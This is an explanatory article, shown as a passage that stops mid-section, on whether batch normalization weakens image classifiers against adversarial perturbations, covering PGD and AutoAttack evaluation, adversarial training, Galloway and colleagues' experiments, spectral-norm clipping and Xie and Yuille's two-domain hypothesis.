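# Batch normalization and adversarial robustness: the case against it, the case for it, and the alternatives

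## Batch normalization and adversarial training explained

Batch normalization (BN) is a neural network layer that rescales the numbers passing through it, using averages over the group of inputs the network is processing. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced it in *Batch Normalization* to speed up the training of image classifiers. It soon became a standard part of convolutional networks, which classify a picture by sliding small learned filters across it. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give the right label after someone has altered the picture slightly to make it fail. Critics argue that BN makes ordinarily trained classifiers easier to fool. They also argue that it undermines adversarial training, the main defense, when clean and altered pictures share one set of averages. Other researchers have recommended using BN in adversarial training.

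### What the layer computes

A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of grids, one for each filter. Each grid is a channel, and the numbers in it are activations. Training proceeds in batches, typically of 32 to 256 pictures. For each channel, BN takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the activations, over every picture in the batch and every position in the grid. It then replaces each activation x with

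y = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + β

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the two parts of the formula. The mean and variance are the *normalization statistics*, which the layer computes from the data without learning them. The scale γ and the offset β are the *affine parameters*, one pair per channel, which the network learns by gradient descent. Ioffe and Szegedy added them because forcing every channel to mean 0 and variance 1 would limit what the layer could represent. If γ equals σ and β equals μ, the layer returns the original activations.

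Batch normalization (BN) was introduced because each layer's inputs keep shifting during training as the layers before it change. On ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the original network needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Adding BN alone cut that to 13.3 million. With BN, a higher learning rate and a few other changes, the network reached the same accuracy in 2.1 million steps.

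### Training mode and inference mode

During training, BN uses the statistics of the current batch, so the output for one picture depends on the others. Suppose a batch holds two pictures, and a channel gives the value 2 for the first. If the second picture's value is 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 1, and the first picture's normalized value is −1. If the second picture's value is 0 instead, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is still 1, and the first picture's normalized value is +1.

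Ioffe and Szegedy considered this dependence on the rest of the batch useful. The other examples change at random from step to step, and the resulting noise makes the network less likely to memorize its training set. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, considered it a weakness because two batches that differ in a single example give every example a different internal representation, and stacking BN layers amplifies the difference.

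Nobody wants a deployed classifier's answer to depend on which other pictures happen to arrive with it. The layer therefore keeps *running statistics*, averages of the batch statistics that it stores during training, and uses those at test time. With μ and σ now constants, and leaving out c, the formula becomes

y = (γ/σ) · x + (β − γμ/σ)

At test time, batch normalization is a fixed affine map, a multiplication followed by an addition. *Group Normalization* (Wu and He, 2018) points out that, strictly, no normalization takes place at this stage. The layer's gain is γ/σ, where γ is the learned scale and σ is the stored standard deviation. If a change to the picture moves the layer's input x by δ, it moves the output y by γδ/σ, whatever else is in the batch. A channel with γ = 1 and σ = 0.1 makes the change ten times larger.

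In training mode, the effect of the same change is harder to trace because it also alters μ and σ, and so affects the outputs for every other picture in the batch. Some changes have no effect. If an attack shifts all the activations in a channel by the same amount across the whole batch, subtracting the batch mean removes the shift completely. In inference mode, the layer would scale the shift by its usual gain and pass it on.

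### Normalizing without the batch

Layer, group and instance normalization use the same formula as batch normalization, with the same learned scale and offset for each channel, but compute their statistics from one image at a time. Wu and He describe all four methods by which activations share a mean and standard deviation, and *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) follows the same scheme. For example, a batch of two images, each with four channels of 2 × 2 activations, has 32 activations.

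| Layer | Activations that share one mean and standard deviation | Size of each set | Number of sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | one channel, both pictures | 8 | 4 |
| Layer normalization | all four channels, one picture | 16 | 2 |
| Instance normalization | one channel, one picture | 4 | 8 |
| Group normalization, two groups | two neighboring channels, one picture | 8 | 4 |

Group normalization includes the other two batch-free methods as extreme cases. With a single group it is layer normalization, and with one channel per group it is instance normalization. None of the three needs running statistics, because the computation is the same in training and at test time. They are not fixed maps even at test time, however, because changing an image also changes its own mean and standard deviation.

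BN was slightly more accurate than group normalization on clean images when batches were large. Wu and He trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet with 32 images per processor and measured validation errors of 23.6% with BN, 24.1% with group normalization, 25.3% with layer normalization and 28.4% with instance normalization. With two images per processor, BN's error rose to 34.7% while group normalization's stayed at 24.1%.

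### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input within a small distance ε of a correctly classified one but which gets a different label. The usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the usual limit is ε = 8/255, so each color value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Some papers write this limit as ε = 8.

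Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) why such tiny changes can be enough. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, then moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The total change therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. Their fast gradient sign method applies this idea to a whole network in one step. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

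Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. It usually starts from a random point within ε of the original picture and repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Here f is the network, y the true label, L the loss and α the step size. If a step lands more than ε from the original input, the projection Π moves the result back to the nearest point within ε. PGD-10 means ten such steps. This version is *untargeted*, since any wrong label counts as a success. A *targeted* attack instead lowers the loss for one chosen wrong label.

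Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and ε. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust PGD, because when they restarted it from 100,000 random points around single pictures, the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

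That confidence was too high for networks with uninformative gradients. *Gradient masking* is apparent robustness that arises when the gradient no longer points toward the nearest adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) traces it to defenses that have non-differentiable steps, are random, or are effectively so deep that their gradients vanish or explode. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still lists masking among the most common reasons that a defense looks effective and is later broken.

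Masking can also come from the scale of a network's outputs. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that when a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, leaving PGD with no direction to move in. Multiplying all the outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing the network's predictions. One CIFAR-10 defense (Atzmon et al., 2019) kept 79.7% accuracy against an improved PGD with that loss, but 40.2% against Croce and Hein's full set of attacks.

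AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one untargeted with the cross-entropy loss and one targeted with a loss that ignores the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients, so gradient masking cannot block it. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell by only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

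According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack was still the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark, in 2026. But papers that report AutoAttack results do not always run all of its attacks. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used a fast version with only the two PGD variants, which leaves out the one attack that needs no gradients.

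### Training on adversarial pictures

Adversarial training attacks the network while it is still learning. For each batch, PGD searches for perturbations that raise the current network's loss, and the weights then move to lower the loss on the perturbed pictures. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one. Wang and colleagues write the general form as

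loss = (1 − λ) · L(f(x), y) + λ · L(f(x\*), y)

where x is the clean picture and x\* its adversarial version. Setting λ to 0 gives standard training. Setting it to 1 gives *pure adversarial training*, the method of Mądry and colleagues, in which the network learns from adversarial pictures only. Anything between is *mixed adversarial training*, which some papers call hybrid training, and the usual choice is 0.5.

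Mixed training is the older form of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the clean and adversarial losses equal weight on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the error on fast-gradient adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet. They noted that earlier adversarial training had used small models without BN, recommended BN for large ones, and found it important to include both clean and adversarial pictures in each batch. They replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in each batch with adversarial versions, which were weighted to contribute about 23% of the loss. Their robustness results predate the stronger tests. At ε = 8 the network kept 74.5% accuracy against a one-step attack but 3.0% against a repeated version of it.

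The choice of attack matters just as much in recent work on BN. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.5 and ordinary BN layers shared by clean and adversarial images. The network's robust accuracy was 49.75% under PGD-10 at ε = 8/255, but 7.03% under AutoAttack. Roughly 86% or more of the images that survived PGD-10 therefore had an adversarial version within the limit. A comparison of BN with its alternatives using only PGD-10 could miss a failure of this size.

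In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a related method, TRADES, which trains the network to match the label only on the clean image and penalizes differences between its predictions on the clean and adversarial versions. On CIFAR-10, increasing the penalty's weight from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%.

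### Three different questions about BN

Whether BN harms robustness is a different question in ordinary, pure adversarial and mixed adversarial training, because different pictures supply the statistics.

In ordinary training, BN computes its running statistics from clean images only, and the network first applies them to adversarial images at test time. Galloway and colleagues tested whether a network with BN loses more accuracy under attack than a similar network without it, when neither has had any adversarial training.

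In pure adversarial training, BN's running statistics come only from adversarial images, so at test time BN normalizes clean images, rather than adversarial ones, with statistics from a different kind of image. The questions are whether BN still makes training easier when every training image is adversarial, and how it affects the resulting robustness.

Clean and adversarial images share BN layers only in mixed training, and Kurakin and colleagues had recommended that they do. Six years later, Wang and colleagues called this sharing a major bottleneck, arguing that one set of statistics cannot describe both kinds of image. Proposed remedies include separate BN layers for clean and adversarial images (dual BN) and networks with no normalization layers. In a 2024 study of dual BN, Zhang and colleagues blamed the shared affine parameters more than the shared statistics. Neither account, even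 if correct, could explain a weakness of BN in ordinary or pure adversarial training, where all the training images are of one kind.

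## The case that batch normalization makes ordinarily trained networks vulnerable

In a paper for a workshop at the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning, Galloway and colleagues argued that BN makes even ordinarily trained networks less robust. Most defenses are attempts to harden an existing architecture, usually one with BN, and rest on the assumption that BN itself does not reduce robustness. Galloway and colleagues designed their experiments to test that assumption.

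### Information lost in normalizing

At initialization, BN gives every unit the same mean and variance, whatever the network's width or depth. Galloway and colleagues argue that this suppresses the information in the original mean and variance, and that the learned γ and β cannot restore it because the information lost depends on the whole batch. They think this loss matters most near the output. The last layer of a classifier separates clusters of examples, and a clear example should lie further from the boundary than an ambiguous one. If earlier layers have normalized both to the same scale, the network is less able to tell them apart.

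Their illustration uses points on two concentric circles, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which circle a point lies on. They passed two batches of points through a deep linear network with random weights and plotted each layer's activations in two dimensions. With BN, some points already overlapped at the second layer, and the two classes had mixed by the fourteenth. Without BN, the circles stayed apart at any depth, although the activations shrank so much that they had to be magnified 100 times in the plot.

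The classes in this example mix only in training mode. For any one batch, a linear network with BN is an affine map, which turns the two circles into two nested ellipses. Each batch gets a different map, so the classes mix when the plot overlays the two batches. In inference mode, every input passes through the same map, so the ellipses would stay nested. An attacker who alters one picture sent to a deployed classifier therefore gains nothing directly from this effect. The effect could still do harm indirectly, through the weights the network learns while its representations shift from batch to batch.

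When Galloway and colleagues trained small nonlinear networks on the circles, the network with BN was only slightly less robust than the one without it. With random noise added to the test points, it classified 94.83% correctly, compared with 96.06% for the network without BN. But BN made training more sensitive to the learning rate. The network with BN failed to train at a rate of 0.01, while the network without it reached zero training error at rates up to 0.1.

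### Exploding gradients at initialization

For theoretical support they cited *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (Yang, Pennington and colleagues, 2019), which studied fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections (shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output). Yang and colleagues treated the activations in very wide layers as Gaussian and tracked the correlations between examples from layer to layer. They proved that with BN the squared size of the gradient grows by a constant factor with each layer back toward the input. This factor exceeds 1 for essentially every common activation function, and no choice of initial weight variance prevents the growth.

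For ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative values with zero, the factor falls toward π/(π − 1) ≈ 1.467 as the batch grows. A short calculation shows where that number comes from:

1. A normalized activation has mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU its mean square is 1/2 and its mean is 1/√(2π), so its variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341.
2. The next layer's random weights pass on this variance, and BN divides by its square root. Squared changes therefore grow by 1/0.341 ≈ 2.93.
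3. ReLU blocks the gradient at about half the units, which halves its squared size: 2.93/2 ≈ 1.467.

An unnormalized ReLU network can avoid the growth, because doubling the variance of the initial weights exactly offsets the half that ReLU blocks. This adjustment has no effect with BN, because the BN layer divides out the extra scale.

A factor of 1.467 per layer multiplies the squared gradient by about 200 million over 50 layers, and the gradient itself by about 14,000. Over eight layers, the gradient grows less than fivefold. Unlike the mixing of the circles, this growth would also occur in inference mode, because the calculation treats the mean and variance as constants.

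Yang and colleagues also proved that deep networks with BN lose the correlation between batches, which they illustrated with two batches of 64 points that differed in only one point. Galloway and colleagues based their claim about distances between inputs on this result.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small attack of size ε raises the loss by roughly ε times the size of the loss gradient with respect to the input. Exploding input gradients would therefore make a trained network easy to attack. But the theorem about exploding gradients in BN networks covers only random weights, and Yang and colleagues found that training largely corrects the explosion. The first training step gives the early layers very large updates, which enlarge their weights, and with BN larger weights mean smaller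 gradients. After that step the gradients varied far less from layer to layer. In a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, the gradients of all layers were about equal relative to their weights after ten epochs (passes through the training set). The lasting damage was to networks deeper than about 50 layers, which failed to train.

Gradient explosion may not be inevitable even at initialization, since *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) presents a form of BN that avoids it. It also poorly explains the loss of robustness in the networks where that loss is clearest. Many of those networks have about eight layers, and Galloway and colleagues report that a single BN layer is enough to cause severe vulnerability, even though gradients then have no stack of BN layers through which to multiply.

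### Accuracy with and without the layer

Their experimental evidence is stronger than this theory. Galloway and colleagues worked mainly with VGG networks, plain stacks of convolutional layers designed without BN, so adding or removing it changes little else. They trained an eight-layer version, VGG8, on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They also trained two versions of a WideResNet, a 28-layer network with skip connections. One had the usual BN layers. The other used Fixup, an initialization scheme that makes most BN layers unnecessary, and kept only one, before the classifier. For ImageNet, they downloaded VGG networks that others had trained with and without BN.

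The table gives accuracy in percent, first without BN (or with Fixup) and then with BN. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, which count a prediction as correct if the true label is among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Data and network | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | 92.6 → 94.5 | 83.6 → 78.1 | 27.1 → 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | 87.9 → 88.7 | 79 → 73 | 52.9 → 35.7 |
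| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 94.6 → 95.9 | 69 → 58 | 20.3 → 14.9 |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 88.6 → 89.8 | 49.2 → 50.0 | 37.1 → 26.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG-13 | 89.3 → 90.4 | 52.6 → 52.1 | 29.2 → 20.6 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 90.4 → 91.5 | 60.7 → 65.4 | 32.8 → 22.0 |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 90.9 → 91.8 | 64.9 → 68.8 | 34.2 → 24.5 |

In every row, BN raises clean accuracy a little and lowers accuracy under PGD by more. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD falls by 8.5 to 11 points, while top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, falls by 2.4 to 4.2 points.

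BN's effect on robustness to random noise was less consistent. It made the CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks more sensitive to noise but helped the two largest ImageNet networks. On CIFAR-10-C, a test set with 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, snow and image compression, BN raised the average error by only 1.6 to 2 points. The harm was concentrated in the four kinds of noise, where networks with BN did worse at every intensity. BN lowered the accuracy of 13-layer VGGs under Gaussian noise from 64.5% to 43.6%. For some other corruptions it made no clear difference, and it improved the WideResNet's accuracy on pictures with altered contrast by 4.9 points. These results therefore show that BN reduces robustness to small adversarial perturbations and to noise on small images, but not robustness in general.

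The attacks were mild and were not intended as a formal security evaluation. PGD took 20 steps, with a limit of ε = 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Because the pixel values ran from about −2 to 2, that limit is roughly 1.9 on the scale of 0 to 255, less than a quarter of the usual 8. On ImageNet the limit was well under 1. Doubling the number of steps lowered one network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the attack had more or less converged within these limits. Removing BN slows an ordinarily trained network's loss of accuracy as attacks get stronger but does not prevent it, and under heavier attack the difference almost disappears. In a separate ImageNet test with larger steps, VGG-11's top-1 accuracy fell to 1.2% without BN and 0.3% with it.

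Gradient masking could also have produced the gap, if PGD's gradients were less informative in the networks without BN. To rule this out, Galloway and colleagues made adversarial images on one ImageNet network and tested them on others. VGG-13 with BN had 42.9% top-1 accuracy on images made on VGG-11 without BN, while VGG-13 without BN had 58.2% on images made on VGG-11 with BN. The team concluded that the networks with BN really were weaker.

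That comparison changes both the source of the attack and its target. When the source is fixed, which VGG-13 is more vulnerable depends on the source. Pictures from the unnormalized VGG-11 reduced accuracy to 37.8% on the unnormalized VGG-13 and 42.9% on the normalized one, while pictures from the normalized VGG-11 reduced it to 58.2% and 45.0%. Attacks transferred best between networks of the same kind, and attacks made on unnormalized networks transferred better overall. The test gives some evidence against masking but isn't conclusive. AutoAttack would have been a better check, but it appeared a year later.

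### Architecture and clean accuracy

Other features of a network can affect its robustness more than BN does. On CIFAR-10, VGG8 with BN kept 35.7% accuracy under PGD, while the WideResNet with nearly all its BN layers removed kept 20.3%. On ImageNet, a DenseNet-121 with BN kept 34.8%, more than the unnormalized VGG-13, VGG-16 or VGG-19. These results are consistent with the claim that adding BN to a given network makes it more vulnerable, but they show that the presence of BN is a poor guide when choosing between architectures.

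A harder objection is that BN may reduce robustness only by speeding up training, and that any network would lose robustness in the same way if trained for long enough. After the same number of epochs, a network with BN has usually fitted its data more closely than one without. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that training past the point of lowest training loss can still improve test accuracy while severely damaging robustness, because the last few points of accuracy require much larger gradients.

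Longer training runs on CIFAR-10 allow a rough check. Galloway and colleagues trained VGGs of several depths for up to 350 epochs, using a higher initial learning rate for those with BN, and found gaps of 10 to 15 points under PGD at equal depth. Pairs with similar clean accuracy point in both directions:

- VGG11 without BN reached 90.4% clean and 53.7% under PGD. VGG8 with BN reached 90.5% and 40.6%.
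- VGG13 without BN reached 91.7% clean and 40.3% under PGD. VGG11 with BN reached 91.2% and 43.8%.

The first pair suggests that BN greatly reduces robustness, beyond its effect on clean accuracy. In the second pair, the network with BN is more robust, although the networks differ in depth and the one with BN has clean accuracy half a point lower. Depth and clean accuracy clearly account for part of the results in these tables.

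The clearest evidence that BN affects robustness separately from clean accuracy comes from a much simpler network, with two hidden layers, trained on MNIST. Its clean accuracy was 97.9% with one BN layer and 98.0% without. Under an iterative attack with ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell to 22.9% with BN and 66.7% without. The difference in clean accuracy, less than a tenth of a point, cannot explain the 44-point difference under attack. But a small fully connected network that classifies handwritten digits is very different from the models people deploy.

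### Batch size and depth

If dependence on the batch causes the vulnerability, batch size should affect robustness. Galloway and colleagues trained fully connected networks of many depths on MNIST with a range of batch sizes. With BN, networks could learn the task only up to a maximum depth, which rose with batch size but soon leveled off, as the mean-field theory predicts. Among networks of about 25 layers or fewer, which did learn the task, larger batches gave lower robustness. Networks without BN showed no such conflict between clean accuracy and robustness.

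This result fits poorly with the argument from batch dependence. In a large batch, each picture has less influence on the mean and variance, and they fluctuate less from step to step. If those fluctuations caused the vulnerability, larger batches should have reduced it. The result fits better with Ioffe and Szegedy's view that the noise from other examples in the batch is useful. In this experiment, the learning rate also rose in proportion to batch size and the number of weight updates per epoch fell, but the networks without BN went through the same changes.

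The paper also tries to measure the lost information directly, by estimating how many bits a trained network's output carries about its input. The expectation was that robust networks would compress more and so have lower estimates. But among the networks with BN, the estimate was low in some of the settings where robustness was poor. The lowest estimate for any network with BN was about 4.3 bits, and networks without BN almost always had estimates similar to or below that. By this measure, the networks without BN discarded at least as much information and were still more robust. The paper suggests that BN might lead to too much compression, or the wrong kind, and leaves the question to future work.

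### Input dimension and weight decay

Galloway and colleagues also took up a dispute over whether larger images are inherently easier to attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had proved that at initialization, for most standard architectures, vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs d. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula for the change in a single unit's output, εmn, shows why. With n = d inputs and the usual initial weights of size m = 1/√d, the change is ε√d. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples d, which doubles the change. In Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' experiments, the pattern persisted after training, though strong regularization weakened and eventually removed it.

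Galloway and colleagues objected that BN had been a confounding factor in those experiments, and argued that trained networks need not follow the pattern. Their remedy was weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. For a linear classifier with weight vector w, the output is the length of w times the picture's distance from the decision boundary. Training can therefore lower the loss by moving the boundary away from the examples or by making w longer, but only moving the boundary helps against an attack. Weight decay discourages lengthening w, and Galloway and colleagues used a larger penalty for larger images.

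In one experiment, MNIST images were enlarged from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112. Without weight decay, a linear classifier's accuracy under attack at a width of 84 was about a tenth of what it was at the original width. With weight decay, it stayed between 96% and 100% of the original figure at all three larger sizes, and weight decay lowered clean accuracy by about 1% or less.

The network with two hidden layers shows how BN and weight decay interact. The figures are accuracies under attack at ε = 0.1.

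| Image width | No BN, no decay | BN, no decay | No BN, decay | BN, decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

The paper's abstract says that substituting weight decay for BN is enough to remove the effect of input dimension, but in the table weight decay alone accounts for this. Without weight decay, accuracy falls as the images grow even when the network has no BN, and with it, accuracy is nearly flat whether or not the network has BN. BN separately lowers accuracy by about 22 points at either size, and it also lowers clean accuracy (93.3% against 97.0% at width 84). Ioffe and Szegedy had suggested that a network with BN needs less regularization, but anyone who follows that advice and drops weight decay may lose much more robustness than the clean test scores show.

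### Gain and the weights before it

A simpler explanation than lost information is that BN amplifies perturbations, because at test time it multiplies them by γ/σ. But a large γ/σ is not necessarily harmful, because σ depends on the weights of the previous layer. Scaling those weights down shrinks both σ and the perturbation reaching BN by the same factor, so the perturbation leaving BN is unchanged.

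A high gain in a BN layer does not by itself show that a network is vulnerable, because the gain depends on the scale of the preceding weights. Suppose an input a has standard deviation 1 across the training pictures and passes through a weight w and then a BN layer with γ = 1. If w = 0.1, the BN layer's input has σ = 0.1, so its gain is 10. An attack that moves a by 0.05 moves the BN layer's input by 0.005 and its output by 0.05. If w = 1, then σ = 1 and the gain is 1, and the same attack moves both the BN layer's input and its output by 0.05. In general, multiplying the weights by any positive k multiplies σ by k and divides the gain by k, so the two layers together compute the same function.

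The direction of the weights does matter. Suppose a second input varies much less across the pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A unit that takes only this input has σ = 0.1w, so an attack of 0.05 moves the BN layer's output by 0.5 for any positive w, ten times as far as with the first input. An unnormalized unit could become just as sensitive, but it would need a weight of 10, which weight decay would discourage. With BN, a tiny weight has the same effect, so penalizing w does little to limit sensitivity to low-variance inputs. Whether trained networks come to rely on such inputs depends on the features they learn, which other researchers have since studied.

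Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, tested the gain explanation by limiting how far each layer can stretch a change in its input. The largest possible stretch is the layer's spectral norm, which for a BN layer is the largest value of |γ|/√(σ² + c) over its channels. Their method, FastClip, reduces any stretch above a chosen value to that value during training. When they clipped a convolutional layer more tightly, the spectral norm of the BN layer after it rose, as expected from the relation between w and σ, and the spectral norm of the two layers combined fell only slightly.

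The doctoral thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports the same results for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The attacks are PGD with 50 steps at ε = 0.02 and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), another gradient-based method. FastClip holds the convolutional and fully connected layers to a spectral norm of about 1 in every row except the first.

| Treatment of BN | Clean | PGD | CW |
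|---|---|---|---|
| Kept, with no clipping anywhere | 94.8% | 22.2% | 13.9% |
| Kept as it is | 95.3% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| Clipped to 1 separately | 90.6% | 26.0% | 41.5% |
| Clipped jointly with the preceding convolution | 94.6% | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Removed | 92.1% | 41.4% | 56.3% |

Clipping the spectral norms of the other layers did little to improve accuracy under PGD while BN remained, but then removing BN added 17 points. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues attribute this gain to the large spectral norms that BN layers form with the convolutions before them. Their results only partly support this. Clipping BN separately also limits every layer's spectral norm to about 1, yet it raised accuracy under PGD by only 1.5 points. Under CW, it raised accuracy by more than half as much as removing BN did. Large spectral norms seem to explain some of the vulnerability, and something else about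 BN, or about how networks train without it, explains the rest.

The experiment also lacks a network with neither BN nor clipping, so it cannot show what removing BN would do to an ordinary ResNet. Removing BN also failed with one older clipping method, cutting clean accuracy from 90.0% to 19.8% and slightly lowering accuracy under PGD. A second, more complex architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, could not be trained without BN at its default settings. Its accuracy stayed close to chance with every clipping method tested.

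## The case that shared statistics weaken training on clean and adversarial images

Kurakin and colleagues had recommended that clean and adversarial images share BN layers in mixed training, and in their ImageNet tests, mixing seemed to reduce robustness very little. When half of each batch was adversarial, their network had 75.4% accuracy under a one-step attack at ε = 16 and 77.6% on clean images. When every training image was adversarial, the figures were 75.8% and 76.3%. Xie and Yuille's *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019; published at a conference in 2020) tested with attacks of many more steps and reached the opposite conclusion.

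### Robustness that fades as the attack lengthens

Earlier researchers had tested their training methods under different conditions, so Xie and Yuille compared several methods using a single pipeline, taken from *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They trained a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of ε = 16, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. For each image, the attack used PGD to push the network toward a label chosen at random from the 1,000 classes, with 30 steps in training and up to 2,000 in testing. Robust accuracy was the share of attacked images that the network still labeled correctly, so any wrong label counted as an error, even if it wasn't the attack's target.

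They compared three methods, all using ordinary BN layers. The first was mixed training with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. The second was logit pairing, which Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. It adds a penalty to mixed training whenever the network's raw output scores differ between a picture and its adversarial version. The third was pure adversarial training.

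| Training method | Clean | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 78.0% | 56.2% | 35.6% | 26.6% | 20.9% |
| Mixed with logit pairing | 73.5% | 48.8% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| Pure adversarial | 62.3% | 52.5% | 41.7% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

Under a 2,000-step attack, the robust accuracy of mixed training is 18.3 points below that of pure adversarial training, although mixed training looks like the best method for both clean and robust accuracy under a ten-step attack. Pure adversarial training loses only 0.4 points between 500 and 2,000 steps, while the other two methods lose 5.7 and 4.3 points. Their accuracy was still falling when the test ended, so their final figures of 20.9% and 23.0% probably overstate their robustness.

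Logit pairing had already failed against an attack with many steps. Kannan and colleagues reported that it raised robust accuracy on ImageNet from 1.5% to 27.9%. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released model and cut its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan's team replied that their figures came from other, unreleased models. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also found a much smaller gain than Kannan's team had reported. Xie and Yuille's version did better mainly because they trained it against 30 attack steps. When trained against ten, it kept only 3.3% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack.

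Xie and Yuille also removed the clean pictures gradually, keeping all the adversarial ones in each batch.

| Clean pictures kept | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 78.0% | 77.4% | 75.5% | 73.9% | 68.0% | 62.3% |
| Accuracy under 2,000 steps | 20.9% | 20.3% | 15.3% | 29.1% | 32.1% | 39.2% |

Clean accuracy falls steadily, but robust accuracy drops by more than five points before it rises. Each setting has only one network, so the dip could be due to chance. Even so, the network trained without clean images had the highest robust accuracy, which Xie and Yuille set out to explain.

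### The two-domain hypothesis

Their explanation, the two-domain hypothesis, was that clean and adversarial images come from different domains, or data distributions, and that BN works badly when one set of statistics has to cover both.

An invented channel shows what sharing does. Suppose its activations have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean pictures, and mean 1 and variance 4 on adversarial ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has mean 0.5. Its variance is the average of the two variances, 2.5, plus 0.25 because the two means each lie 0.5 from the middle. The total is 2.75, so the standard deviation is about 1.66. BN subtracts 0.5 and divides by 1.66:

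| Pictures | Before BN: mean, standard deviation | After shared BN | After separate BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0, 1 | −0.30, 0.60 | 0, 1 |
| Adversarial | 1, 2 | 0.30, 1.21 | 0, 1 |

The shared layer standardizes the batch as a whole, but not the clean and adversarial activations separately. If the activations are Gaussian, with γ = 1 and β = 0, a ReLU after this layer lets through 31% of the clean activations and 60% of the adversarial ones. With separate statistics, it lets through half of each. The filters in the next layer have to work on both kinds of input at once.

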